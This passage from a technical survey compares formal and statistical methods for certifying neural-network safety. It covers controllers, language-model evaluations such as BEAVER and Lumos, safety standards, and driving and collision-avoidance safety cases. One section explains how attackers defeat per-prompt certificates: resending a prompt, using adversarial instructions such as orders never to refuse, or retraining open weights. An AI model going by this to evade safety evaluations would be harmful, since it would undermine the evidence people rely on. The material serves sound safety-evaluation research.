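With ε = 0.01, 1,000 steps and τ = 0.0001, the limit rises from 1% to 11%. The first-stage drone controllers described earlier passed a 1% check in one simulator but could not complete the course in a more detailed one.

The runs must also be independent. If 1,000 processors start their random-number generators from the same seed, they all produce the same run, and 1,000 successes provide no more evidence than one.

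A logical check avoids both problems because it uses neither probabilities nor random draws, but it is more sensitive to omissions. If a simulator leaves out a gust of wind that occurs once in a million steps, the estimated failure rate hardly changes, but if the transition formula T leaves it out, the proof may not hold for the deployed system.

Operating records can bound this risk, as they can for inputs outside the verified set. If T permits all of 2,995 steps picked at random from past flights, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of steps fall outside T. A run of 25 steps then has at most a 2.5% chance of including such a step. If future flights resemble past ones, a proof over 25 steps therefore supports a failure probability of at most 2.5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require about 75,000 recorded steps.

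## Applying the two methods to language models

A language model writing a single response has no surroundings to describe, unlike a controller, whose transition formula T has to describe surroundings that nobody fully knows. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network returns a probability for every possible next token. A program draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and calls the network again, until it draws an end marker or the response reaches a maximum length.

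A response is therefore a run, the text so far is the state, and the maximum length is the horizon. For a fixed prompt, the process is a Markov chain whose probabilities all come from the network itself. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

μ(t₁…tₙ) = P(t₁ | prompt) · P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | prompt, t₁…tₙ₋₁)

The standard final layer of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every response is possible, including ones that violate the property. Checking whether *any* run violates the property is therefore pointless, but it is useful to know how probable violations are. Calculating that probability exactly would require checking every response, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁶⁵ responses of 32 tokens.

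The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a violation. Nobody can write "harmful" as a formula over tokens, so each evaluation uses a fixed oracle, a program that reads a response and labels it acceptable or violating. The oracle must always give the same response the same label. It can be a list of forbidden words, a set of rules, or another neural network.

### BEAVER: following the most probable text

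Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute bounds on the probability that a model's response to one prompt is acceptable. They first posted the method in December 2025 and have since updated it. It builds a tree of token sequences:

1. Start with the empty response, which has probability 1.
2. Pick the unresolved sequence with the highest probability.
3. If the sequence is unfinished, call the network once and add a branch for every possible next token. If it is finished, apply the oracle and mark it acceptable or violating.
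4. Repeat until no unresolved sequence is more probable than a chosen cut-off, or until the budget of network calls runs out.

At every moment, each possible response is either marked already or continues an unresolved sequence. If A, V and U are the total probabilities of the acceptable, violating and unresolved sequences, they add up to 1, and

A ≤ P(acceptable) ≤ A + U

Suppose a user asks for a command that lists the files in a folder, and the oracle rejects any response containing "rm", the command that deletes files. The first network call gives "ls" probability 0.85 and "rm" 0.05. Many other tokens share the remaining 0.10, with at most 0.01 each. Any response that starts with "rm" violates the property, so the search can mark that branch as a violation without extending it.

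| Sequence picked | Probability | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1.00 | "rm" violates (0.05) | 0 | 0.95 |
| ls | 0.85 | Ends here 0.50, "-a" 0.30, others 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| ls (finished) | 0.50 | Acceptable | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| ls -a | 0.30 | Ends here 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| ls -a (finished) | 0.30 | Acceptable | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The search has now confirmed 0.80 of the probability as acceptable and 0.05 as violating, leaving 0.15 unresolved. The probability of an acceptable response is therefore certain to lie in [0.80, 0.95]. This took three network calls. Sampling would need roughly 100 responses to give an interval of the same width, and that interval would hold with only 95% confidence.

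Expanding the most probable sequence first takes the fewest model calls to reach a given probability cut-off. A sequence is never more probable than its own beginning, so any method that resolves everything above the cut-off must expand every unfinished sequence above it, and BEAVER expands only those. This order isn't always the best for finding violations. An alternative rule that favoured branches where violations had already been found certified one or two more prompts as risky in each test, but needed 1.3 to 1.7 times as many calls.

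Like bounded model checking, BEAVER considers every response up to a fixed length, without random sampling. But it runs the network instead of encoding it as a formula, and it leaves improbable branches unresolved. Wadhwa and colleagues do not call it bounded model checking.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, use the name "bounded model checking" for a similar idea. (Gross is not the Gros of the Racetrack study.) At each step they keep only the most probable tokens, for example enough to cover 80% of the probability, and group the rest into a single "other" state. The model checker Storm then analyses the resulting Markov chain. For one model and five tokens of text, the chain had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. Covering 80% at each of five steps may leave as much as two thirds of the probability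 in the "other" state, so finding no violations does not show that violations are improbable.

### What BEAVER has certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of three tasks and called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response was below 0.9. For comparison, they built a verifier that finds responses by random sampling.

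| Task | A response violates if | Longest response | Certified risky, of 1,500 | Compared with the sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | It contains one of 3,294 leaked email addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | About the same, with 13 times fewer calls |
| Secure code | It matches a rule for insecure C or C++ code | 32 tokens | 592 | 1.2 times as many, with 1.5 times fewer calls |
| Toxicity | A classifier scores any beginning of it at 0.5 or more | 32 tokens | 969 | 7.6 times as many, with 4.4 times fewer calls |

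The figure of 7.6 compares BEAVER with a sampler that adds up the exact probabilities of the different responses it has drawn, not with statistical model checking. A full sentence has so little probability that the sampler's bounds hardly move. An ordinary hypothesis test counts violations instead. Suppose a prompt produces toxic text 70% of the time. If at least four of ten sampled responses are toxic, we can be about 99% confident that the true rate is above 10%, and a sample of ten will include at least four toxic responses 99% of the time. Ten responses take at most 320 network calls. BEAVER averaged 595 calls per prompt on Gemma-3-12B, whose responses were toxic at least 68% of the time on average, but its bounds are certain.

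Certifying that a prompt is safe is harder, even though "safe" here allows a violation in up to one response in ten. BEAVER often cannot certify this when the model can phrase its answer in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In 301 cases, one of these models decided to refuse a toxic request, but BEAVER certified the answer that followed as safe only once. A refusal can continue in many wordings, each with a tiny probability, so BEAVER leaves most of the probability unresolved.

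The unresolved probability falls slowly as the cut-off is lowered. For one model on the secure-code task, lowering the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the average unresolved probability from 0.39 to 0.15 and raised the number of calls per prompt from about 220 to 6,100. With 0.15 still unresolved, bounded checking cannot show that the failure rate is at most 1%. Statistical checking can show this at 95% confidence from 299 sampled responses, if none of them contains a violation.

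The bounds also depend on how the program picks tokens. The main results are for a program that draws each token with exactly the probability the network gives it. If the program always takes the most probable token instead, the number of risky secure-code prompts for the same model falls from 103 to 85, and every other prompt is safe.

### Looking for rare violations

A search can also look for violations directly. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compare a network's internal activations on harmful and harmless answers, and use the difference to guess which branches lead to harm. The resulting lower bound is valid even if the guess is wrong, because the method adds up only the probabilities of violations it has found. They asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, plain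 sampling found no violation, which showed only that the probability of one was below about 5%. The guided search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million.

Such a lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the method and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. It certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did in every test, for example 20 compared with 47 on toxicity for Gemma-3-12B. But that test used a 10% threshold, and Nazeri and colleagues designed the method for much rarer violations.

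*Importance sampling* gives an estimate instead of a bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from an unsafe version of the model, made so that harmful responses are common. The method weights each harmful response by μ(s)/μ′(s), its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimate needs far fewer samples than plain sampling, but Nazeri and colleagues point out that it has no guarantee of accuracy.

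### From one prompt to many

Each BEAVER certificate covers one prompt, because changing the prompt changes every probability in the tree. Even replacing one word with a synonym can matter. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in "The player won because" with other words, the next three tokens were much more likely to lean male for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock".

Sampling extends the result to a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues combined ordinary requests with adversarial instructions, such as an order never to refuse, to produce 4,096 to 10,000 prompts per task. They ran BEAVER on 300 of these, chosen at random, and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval from the number certified as risky. For each of the five models, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky, with 95% confidence. The certificate for each prompt is exact, and only the step from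 300 prompts to all of them is statistical.

Only the lower end of that interval applies to the true share of risky prompts, because the count treats undecided prompts as not risky. To get an upper limit, we have to count them as risky. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 54 of Qwen3-4B's prompts as risky and 142 as safe, so the true share is between about 14% and 58%.

### Lumos: writing down what to sample

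*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying prompt distributions. The user defines a graph whose nodes are the building blocks of a prompt, such as questions, medical facts or objects on a road, and whose edges link the nodes that belong together. The program picks nodes at random, fills them into a template, sends the prompt to the model and passes the answer to an oracle, which *Lumos* calls a judge. It repeats this n times from the same starting state, so that the results are independent, and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval.

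One such program tests whether a model that reads images can advise a driver. It places a barrier or nothing in front of a car, has a driving simulator render the scene in heavy rain, and asks whether the car must stop. The program knows the right answer because it placed the barrier. Chaudhary and colleagues ran 200 scenes for each test on two small models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer:

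| Test | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the car stop? | Llava | 0.19 to 0.30 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| | Qwen2-VL | 0.49 to 0.61 | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 0.89 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| | Qwen2-VL | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 0.58 to 0.73 | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| | Qwen2-VL | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.91 |

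Chaudhary and colleagues present the result for right turns in rain as a critical safety failure, but the error in their example is a cautious one. The correct answer in that test is always "yes", and Qwen2-VL's answer is not to turn because visibility is poor. Llava's low score for stopping in clear weather looks more dangerous, since one of its wrong answers is to drive on towards a visible barrier.

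Lumos can also call BEAVER for each sampled prompt. Each prompt then gives a lower and an upper bound instead of a yes or no, so a binomial interval does not apply. Lumos averages the lower and upper bounds separately and widens each average by a margin based on how much the prompts vary, using half of δ for each. In ten privacy tests with 50 prompts each, the intervals for Qwen-3 (4B) averaged 0.52 to 0.76 for the probability of *not* revealing an email address. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing one. Users would probably see fewer leaks, because the interval was 0.94 to 0.99 when the tests drew one response per prompt with the model's default settings.

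### Forecasts beyond the test

None of these certificates can guarantee more than its sample supports. A thousand queries without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most 0.3%, which still allows 270 failures in 90,000 queries. Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. For each test query, they measure the probability of an unwanted output, which they can usually compute from the token probabilities even when the output is far too rare to observe. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

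One forecasting method converts each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory predicts that, for many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line continues, −ln p falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

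In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were off by much more than a factor of ten.

A forecast is weaker than a certificate because it depends on the line continuing, and no δ limits the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a query contains one particular phrase. If no test query contains that phrase, the ten highest scores give no sign of the misbehavior, just as most starting points in the running example give no sign of the spike. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Even so, a developer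 deciding whether to release a model learns more from a rough forecast than from a certificate that allows 270 failures.

### Replacing the model with an automaton

Another approach is to convert the language model into a form that older verification tools can handle. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (October 2026) try this with weighted automata in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and a weight for every move between them, and it computes a text's probability by multiplying and adding weights. Well-known algorithms can compare two such automata or check their properties.

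The conversion has two steps. The first turns a one-layer transformer into a recurrent network. The transformer's output for a token is a weighted average over all earlier tokens, which a recurrent network can compute by keeping running totals. (The printed construction divides by the total twice, but removing one division fixes it.) The second step evaluates the recurrent network on every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length, arranges the results in a large matrix, and finds a small automaton that approximately reproduces the matrix. Agarwal and colleagues bound the error from this approximation.

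The matrix has a row for every possible beginning of a token sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings of up to three tokens, it has more than 100 trillion rows. The paper also proposes a statistical test of whether a model's outputs match a given automaton, but the number of samples needed grows almost as fast as the number of rows. The paper does not apply the method to a real transformer, and it describes this exponential growth as a basic obstacle.

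### When the oracle is wrong

Certificates from both methods concern the oracle's label, not harm itself. Let F be the share of responses that the oracle flags, and m the share of truly harmful responses that it misses. Then the true rate of harm is at most

F / (1 − m)

If a test shows that F is at most 1% and the oracle's miss rate m is 40%, the true rate of harmful responses could be as high as 1.7%. People can estimate m by labelling a random sample of responses, but when harm is rare, the sample will contain few harmful ones. False alarms make the measured rate too high. If one response in 10,000 is harmful and the oracle wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 99% of its flags are false.

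Some of the oracles above are crude. One of Nazeri and colleagues' tests counted any response that named one of three software packages as harmful, so its "violations" included a response that warned that hacking is illegal and then named a common networking package. Results also depend on the threshold. In an earlier test by Wadhwa and colleagues, raising the toxicity threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced one model's risky prompts from 243 to 201 out of 318.

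Their oracles also accept an unfinished response if it has not yet broken a rule. In the secure-code test, one reasoning model's draft code passed the oracle in 164 cases, but its final answer was risky in 80 of them. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft had passed because it stopped before the insecure line. A certificate for 32 tokens likewise does not cover what the model would write after them.

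### Attackers and agents

An attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly. If one response in ten violates the property, which BEAVER's threshold permits for a "safe" prompt, 22 attempts produce at least one violation about 90% of the time. The attacker can also write a new prompt. The adversarial instructions in Wadhwa and colleagues' tests come from at most ten basic templates per task, so the results do not cover attacks outside those templates. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it, but the certificate holds only for the original weights. A certificate that a prompt is risky is more robust, because an attacker can use that same prompt.

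In an agent, a language model's outputs trigger actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and the model then reads the results. These results come from outside the network, so their probabilities are unknown and BEAVER cannot compute the bounds. Length is another obstacle, since an agent may write many thousands of tokens.

Sampling can handle both difficulties if someone builds a simulated environment. Lumos does this for conversations. In one of its programs, the simulated user asks a milder question after a refusal and one closer to a harmful goal after an answer. Each whole conversation counts as one run, so the model's replies can influence later questions without making the runs dependent on each other. For an agent, the tester also has to reset the agent's files, accounts and memory before every run. The resulting interval applies only to the simulated user or environment,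 and a real attacker may use a better strategy.

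## Choosing and combining the methods for a safety claim

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The kind of evidence to look for depends on the system and on the claim:

| Situation | Method it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small controller with a written specification | Bounded | A verifier can settle many single decisions in seconds and can cover a short loop |
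| Large perception network | Statistical | Nobody can write "pedestrian" as a formula over pixels, and the cost of sampling is predictable |
| Adversarial inputs | Bounded | An attacker does not draw inputs from the tested distribution |
| Random environment | Statistical | A very unlikely sequence of events need not make the whole system "unsafe" |
| Black-box access only | Statistical | A formula needs the weights |
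| A need for counterexamples | Bounded for rare failures, statistical for common ones | A solver can find a failure however rare it is, but random runs find common ones with less work |
| A need for a failure rate | Statistical | A counterexample does not show how often the system fails |
| Unlimited running time | Bounded, with an invariant or k-induction | Neither basic method covers steps beyond the horizon |

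Many systems fit several rows that favour different methods. A camera-based driving network is large, which favours sampling, but someone can stick a misleading pattern on a road sign, which favours a proof.

### What the required failure rates cost in testing

IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that operates continuously, each level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. The table takes the most lenient rate that each level allows and applies the clean-record rule:

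| Requirement | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time on one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| Catastrophic failure of a civil aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

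The aviation figure is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this figure would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems.

The numbers are much smaller for a system that acts only in an emergency, such as one that shuts down a reactor. For these systems, IEC 61508 limits failures per demand, and the lenient end of SIL 4 is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. An engineer can show this with about 30,000 simulated emergencies.

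### Why testing alone falls short

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. One failure is also too few for a reliable estimate.

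Fixing faults as they appear does not help enough. In data that Butler and Finelli used, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Common faults show up early, so the ones that remain are rare. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that a safety case needs a long run without failures after the last fix. Their argument applies especially to neural networks, because retraining can change every weight.

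Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. In their model, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is only 50%. A 50% chance of running a billion hours without a failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

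Engineers protect hardware by duplicating it, but two versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent across all inputs, both versions would fail on 1 input in a million. If they are independent only among the difficult inputs, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of all inputs, or 1 in 10,000.

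### Replies to the argument

Simulating 3 billion hours at 100 times real speed on 10,000 processors takes about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that much faster computers have made very extensive testing feasible, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the testing software and the oracle are correct. If there is one chance in a hundred that the simulator leaves out a dangerous condition, more runs will not reduce that chance.

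They also say that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, so their argument doesn't set a fixed numerical limit for all software.

Another reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, combine testing with earlier evidence, such as proofs about a car's emergency systems. The assessor states only a prior confidence c that the failure rate is at most some ambitious goal g. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If n runs produce no failure, the probability that the failure rate is at most ε is then at least

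c / (c + (1 − c) · ((1 − ε)/(1 − g))ⁿ)

Unlike 1 − δ, this is a probability that the system meets the limit. With c = 0.9 and a goal 100 times stricter than the limit, reaching 95% takes about 0.75/ε runs instead of 3/ε. With c = 0.5, it takes almost 3/ε. Even with c = 0.9, verifying the aviation figure would take about 750 million failure-free hours, and Zhao and colleagues agree that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

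Someone also has to justify c. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from how often similar systems really were free of safety faults after being proved so in a similar way. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected such figures. The 234 false proofs that Manino and colleagues found in one version of ESBMC are a rare example of such data.

The third reply changes the design. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a formula that any engineer can calculate with simple arithmetic. A complex channel, such as a neural network, works alongside a channel simple enough that it may contain no faults at all, and either one can keep the system safe. If the complex channel fails on a fraction p of demands, and the simple one contains a fault with probability q, then

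probability that both fail on a demand ≤ p · q

This avoids the problem with two ordinary versions, because a difficult input cannot create a fault in a program that has none. But both numbers are uncertain, and a mistake in the shared requirements could make both too optimistic.

A proof about the simple channel is evidence that q is small. Engineers have to plan for such a proof early, because Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if the design suits it.

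### What the standards accept as evidence

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the part of ISO/IEC 24029 on formal methods, states that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness but that proving it "requires some form of formal analysis". The methods it lists include solvers, reachability analysis and model checking. It also warns that local properties do not extend to other images, and that global properties are hard to state when a single input, such as a pixel, has no meaning of its own.

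ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) has a companion part on statistical methods, which was still a draft in December 2025. The draft calls sampling-based estimates of failure complementary to formal methods but "not sound", meaning that they can miss violations. It also warns that, for systems that run in a loop, sampling may miss sequences that lead to an unsafe state.

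Under the draft, a network passes if its probability of a violation is below a threshold fixed before the test. The rule does not mention a confidence level, and one of the draft's examples, multi-level splitting, gives estimates without a δ. A careful assessor would compare the threshold with an upper confidence bound on the probability, as GS and colleagues did.

IEC 61508 is older and not specific to neural networks. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, yet notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. Most of its advice concerns good development practice, and Littlewood and Strigini find it "astonishing" that its users still do not agree on what failure rate they can claim after following that advice. They make a similar criticism of DO-178B, an aviation software standard: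 it accepts other evidence because nobody can demonstrate the required failure probability.

### Local proofs at sampled images

A local proof covers every small change to one image, while sampling can show how often such proofs succeed on new images. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, put the two together:

1. Draw a large random sample of images.
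2. For each image, record the network's score, which is the probability that it assigns to its own answer, and the radius within which no change alters that answer.
3. For each score κ, let M(κ) be the smallest radius among the sampled images with a score of at least κ.

The result is a curve, M(κ), that gives a radius for any new image based on its score κ. With the settings used in the larger experiments, the guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, fewer than 1% of images with a score of at least κ have a radius below M(κ). It applies to every κ that enough of the sampled images reach.

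The sample size doesn't depend on the network or the number of pixels, because each image is reduced to two numbers, a score and a radius. The experiment needed 989,534 images so that, with high probability, the sample contained at least one image of every combination "score at least κ, radius below ρ" that occurs more than once in 10,000 images. For one combination chosen in advance, about 46,000 clean samples would be enough. The larger sample is needed because the user can choose κ and ρ afterwards.

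Whether anything is proved depends on how step 2 finds the radius. For networks with up to 1.7 million parameters, Blohm and colleagues used a verifier, so every radius was a proven lower bound and only the step from the sample to new images was statistical. For networks with up to 9.5 million parameters, they used an attack and recorded the distance at which it first succeeded. A better attack might succeed at a smaller distance, so these radii are not proven lower bounds, and the guarantee covers only the attack they used.

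They compared the curves with 10,000 unseen test images per run. The results agreed with the guarantee in 78 of 80 runs with the verifier and 133 of 150 with the attack. One likely reason for the exceptions is that the samples were noisy copies of a much smaller set of images.

Such a mismatch can matter a great deal. Let τ be the total variation distance between the sampled images and those in use. Blohm and colleagues prove that the 1% limit then becomes

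(0.0001 + τ) / (0.01 − τ)

With τ = 0.001 the limit is already 12%, and with τ = 0.005 it is above 100% and says nothing.

### Proofs for every cell of the state space

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) computed a failure probability without sampling any runs. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Katz of Reluplex.) They studied a version of VerticalCAS, the system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its networks each have four inputs and 125 ReLUs.

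The possible flight situations were divided into small cells. For each cell, a verifier determined all the advice that the network might give there. If there was more than one possibility, the cell was split and its parts were checked again, down to a minimum size.

The next step treats the cells as the states of a Markov decision process. A cell that contains a near collision has probability 1. For every other cell,

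P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Nᵢ of P(c′)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th outcome, such as a particular acceleration by the pilot, and Nᵢ is the set of cells that this outcome can lead to from c under advice a. The formula assumes the worst possible advice and next cell, so P(c) is never too low.

The bound can be far too high. In a simplified version of the problem, it was 1, which is useless, until cells whose possible next cells had very different probabilities were also split. With about 9 million cells, the bound fell to 0.0305. For the full problem, the calculation took about 10 days on nine processor cores and showed that the probability of a near collision is below 0.0605 from any situation 40 seconds before the aircraft meet horizontally.

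The verifier's results are proofs, and the rest is calculation, so the bound has no δ. But the outcome probabilities are assumptions. In the model, a pilot told to climb or descend accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time, and the other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate up, down or not at all. If these figures are wrong, the 0.0605 may be wrong too. The method also suits only networks with few inputs, because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

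### Sampled maps of the safe inputs

Sampling alone can also map where a network is safe. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) presented a tool for this called ε-ProVe. It draws 3,500 random points from a box of inputs and marks the box as safe if all of them satisfy the property, or as unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each half. The ε is the smallest permitted width of a box, not a failure rate.

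The guarantee applies the clean-record rule to many boxes at once. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.5% of the volume of every box marked safe is actually safe. Despite the word "provable" in the title, the tool proves nothing about any particular input. The whole starting range of the running example would qualify as "safe", because only 0.22% of it fails, less than the 0.5% allowed.

The published proof divides the probability of error among only the boxes in the final map, but every box the tool tests has a chance of passing by luck, including those it later splits. With 3,500 points per box, the stated confidence holds for up to about 41,000 tested boxes, so this omission matters only for very detailed maps.

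The maps are quick to make and fairly complete. For one small network, ε-ProVe marked 78.5% of the inputs as safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact method took almost four hours to find that 79.1% were safe. For one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe marked 97.5% as safe in 27 seconds, compared with an estimated safe share of 99.3% based on a million samples.

Such a map can show where to run a verifier. In two cases where ε-ProVe marked the entire input region as safe, Marzari and colleagues then proved the result with a verifier.

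### A small collision-avoidance controller

Suppose an engineer wants to claim that VerticalCAS meets the aviation figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Each method supports a different sentence:

| Evidence | What the safety case could say |
|---|---|
| Proof about single decisions | "For every input in the stated range, the network never gives advice that rule R forbids, assuming exact arithmetic." |
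| Bounded proof of the loop | "From the stated starting positions, the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart in height for 6 seconds, whichever of the modelled accelerations the pilot chooses." |
| Proofs for every cell | "From any modelled situation 40 seconds before the aircraft meet horizontally, the probability of a near collision is below 6.05%, if both aircraft accelerate with the probabilities in the model." |
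| 2,995 simulated encounters without a near collision | "With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of encounters drawn from our encounter model end in a near collision in our simulator." |

To turn these sentences into a claim about flight hours, the engineer needs to know how often dangerous encounters occur. If they occur once in 10,000 flight hours, for example, then at most 1 encounter in 100,000 may end in a collision. The 6.05% bound is about 6,000 times higher than that, but it describes the worst starting situation, and the average encounter is probably much less dangerous.

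Sampling could support the required rate with 300,000 clean encounters, which would take less than four hours at 40 decisions per encounter and a millisecond per decision. But VerticalCAS would probably not pass in the model of Katz and colleagues, because its simulated pilot so often accelerates the wrong way. Better data on how pilots respond would help this safety case more than further runs or a faster verifier. The proofs about single decisions would remain valid regardless of that data.

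### A camera-based driving network

The target for a self-driving car might be at most one death per 100 million miles. To support that target at 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) concludes that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence, since some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles.

The engineer can break the claim into smaller ones, such as one about braking for pedestrians. If a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles and every failure to brake is fatal, the target allows 1 failure in 100,000 encounters. Showing that the car meets this rate takes 300,000 encounters without a failure. The encounters must be separate, so a thousand frames of the same pedestrian count as one.

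A simple emergency brake with its own sensor reduces the testing the network needs. If the probability that the brake contains a fault is at most 1%, the network may miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and 2,995 encounters without a miss are enough. The difficulty is then justifying the 1%, because a proof about the brake's software supports that figure only if the sensor detects the pedestrian.

| Evidence | What the safety case could say |
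|---|---|
| Local proofs for 500 images | "For these 500 images, no change of up to 1/255 per colour value alters the network's answer." |
| Local proofs at 31,635 sampled images | "With 99% confidence, among images with a score of at least κ, fewer than 5% have a robustness radius below M(κ), if new images follow the sampled distribution." |
| The same method with an attack and 989,534 images | "With 99% confidence, among images with a score of at least κ, this attack succeeds within M(κ) on fewer than 1%, if new images follow the sampled distribution." |
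| 2,995 encounters without a miss | "With 95% confidence, the network misses the pedestrian in at most 0.1% of encounters like those we tested." |
| The same test plus an emergency brake | "With 95% confidence in the network's miss rate, and if the brake contains a fault with probability of at most 1%, both fail in at most 1 encounter in 100,000." |
| 300 million miles without a death | "With 95% confidence, this version of the car causes at most one death per 100 million miles on roads like those we tested." |

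The sentences about robustness do not establish that the network's answers are correct. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow with high confidence may keep giving that answer under every small change to the input. Checking correctness requires comparing the answers with the truth, which is the purpose of the tested encounters.

The last sentence applies to one version of the car. Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, but developers keep updating the software. A safety case that counts miles driven by earlier versions also needs evidence that the updates did not make the car more dangerous.
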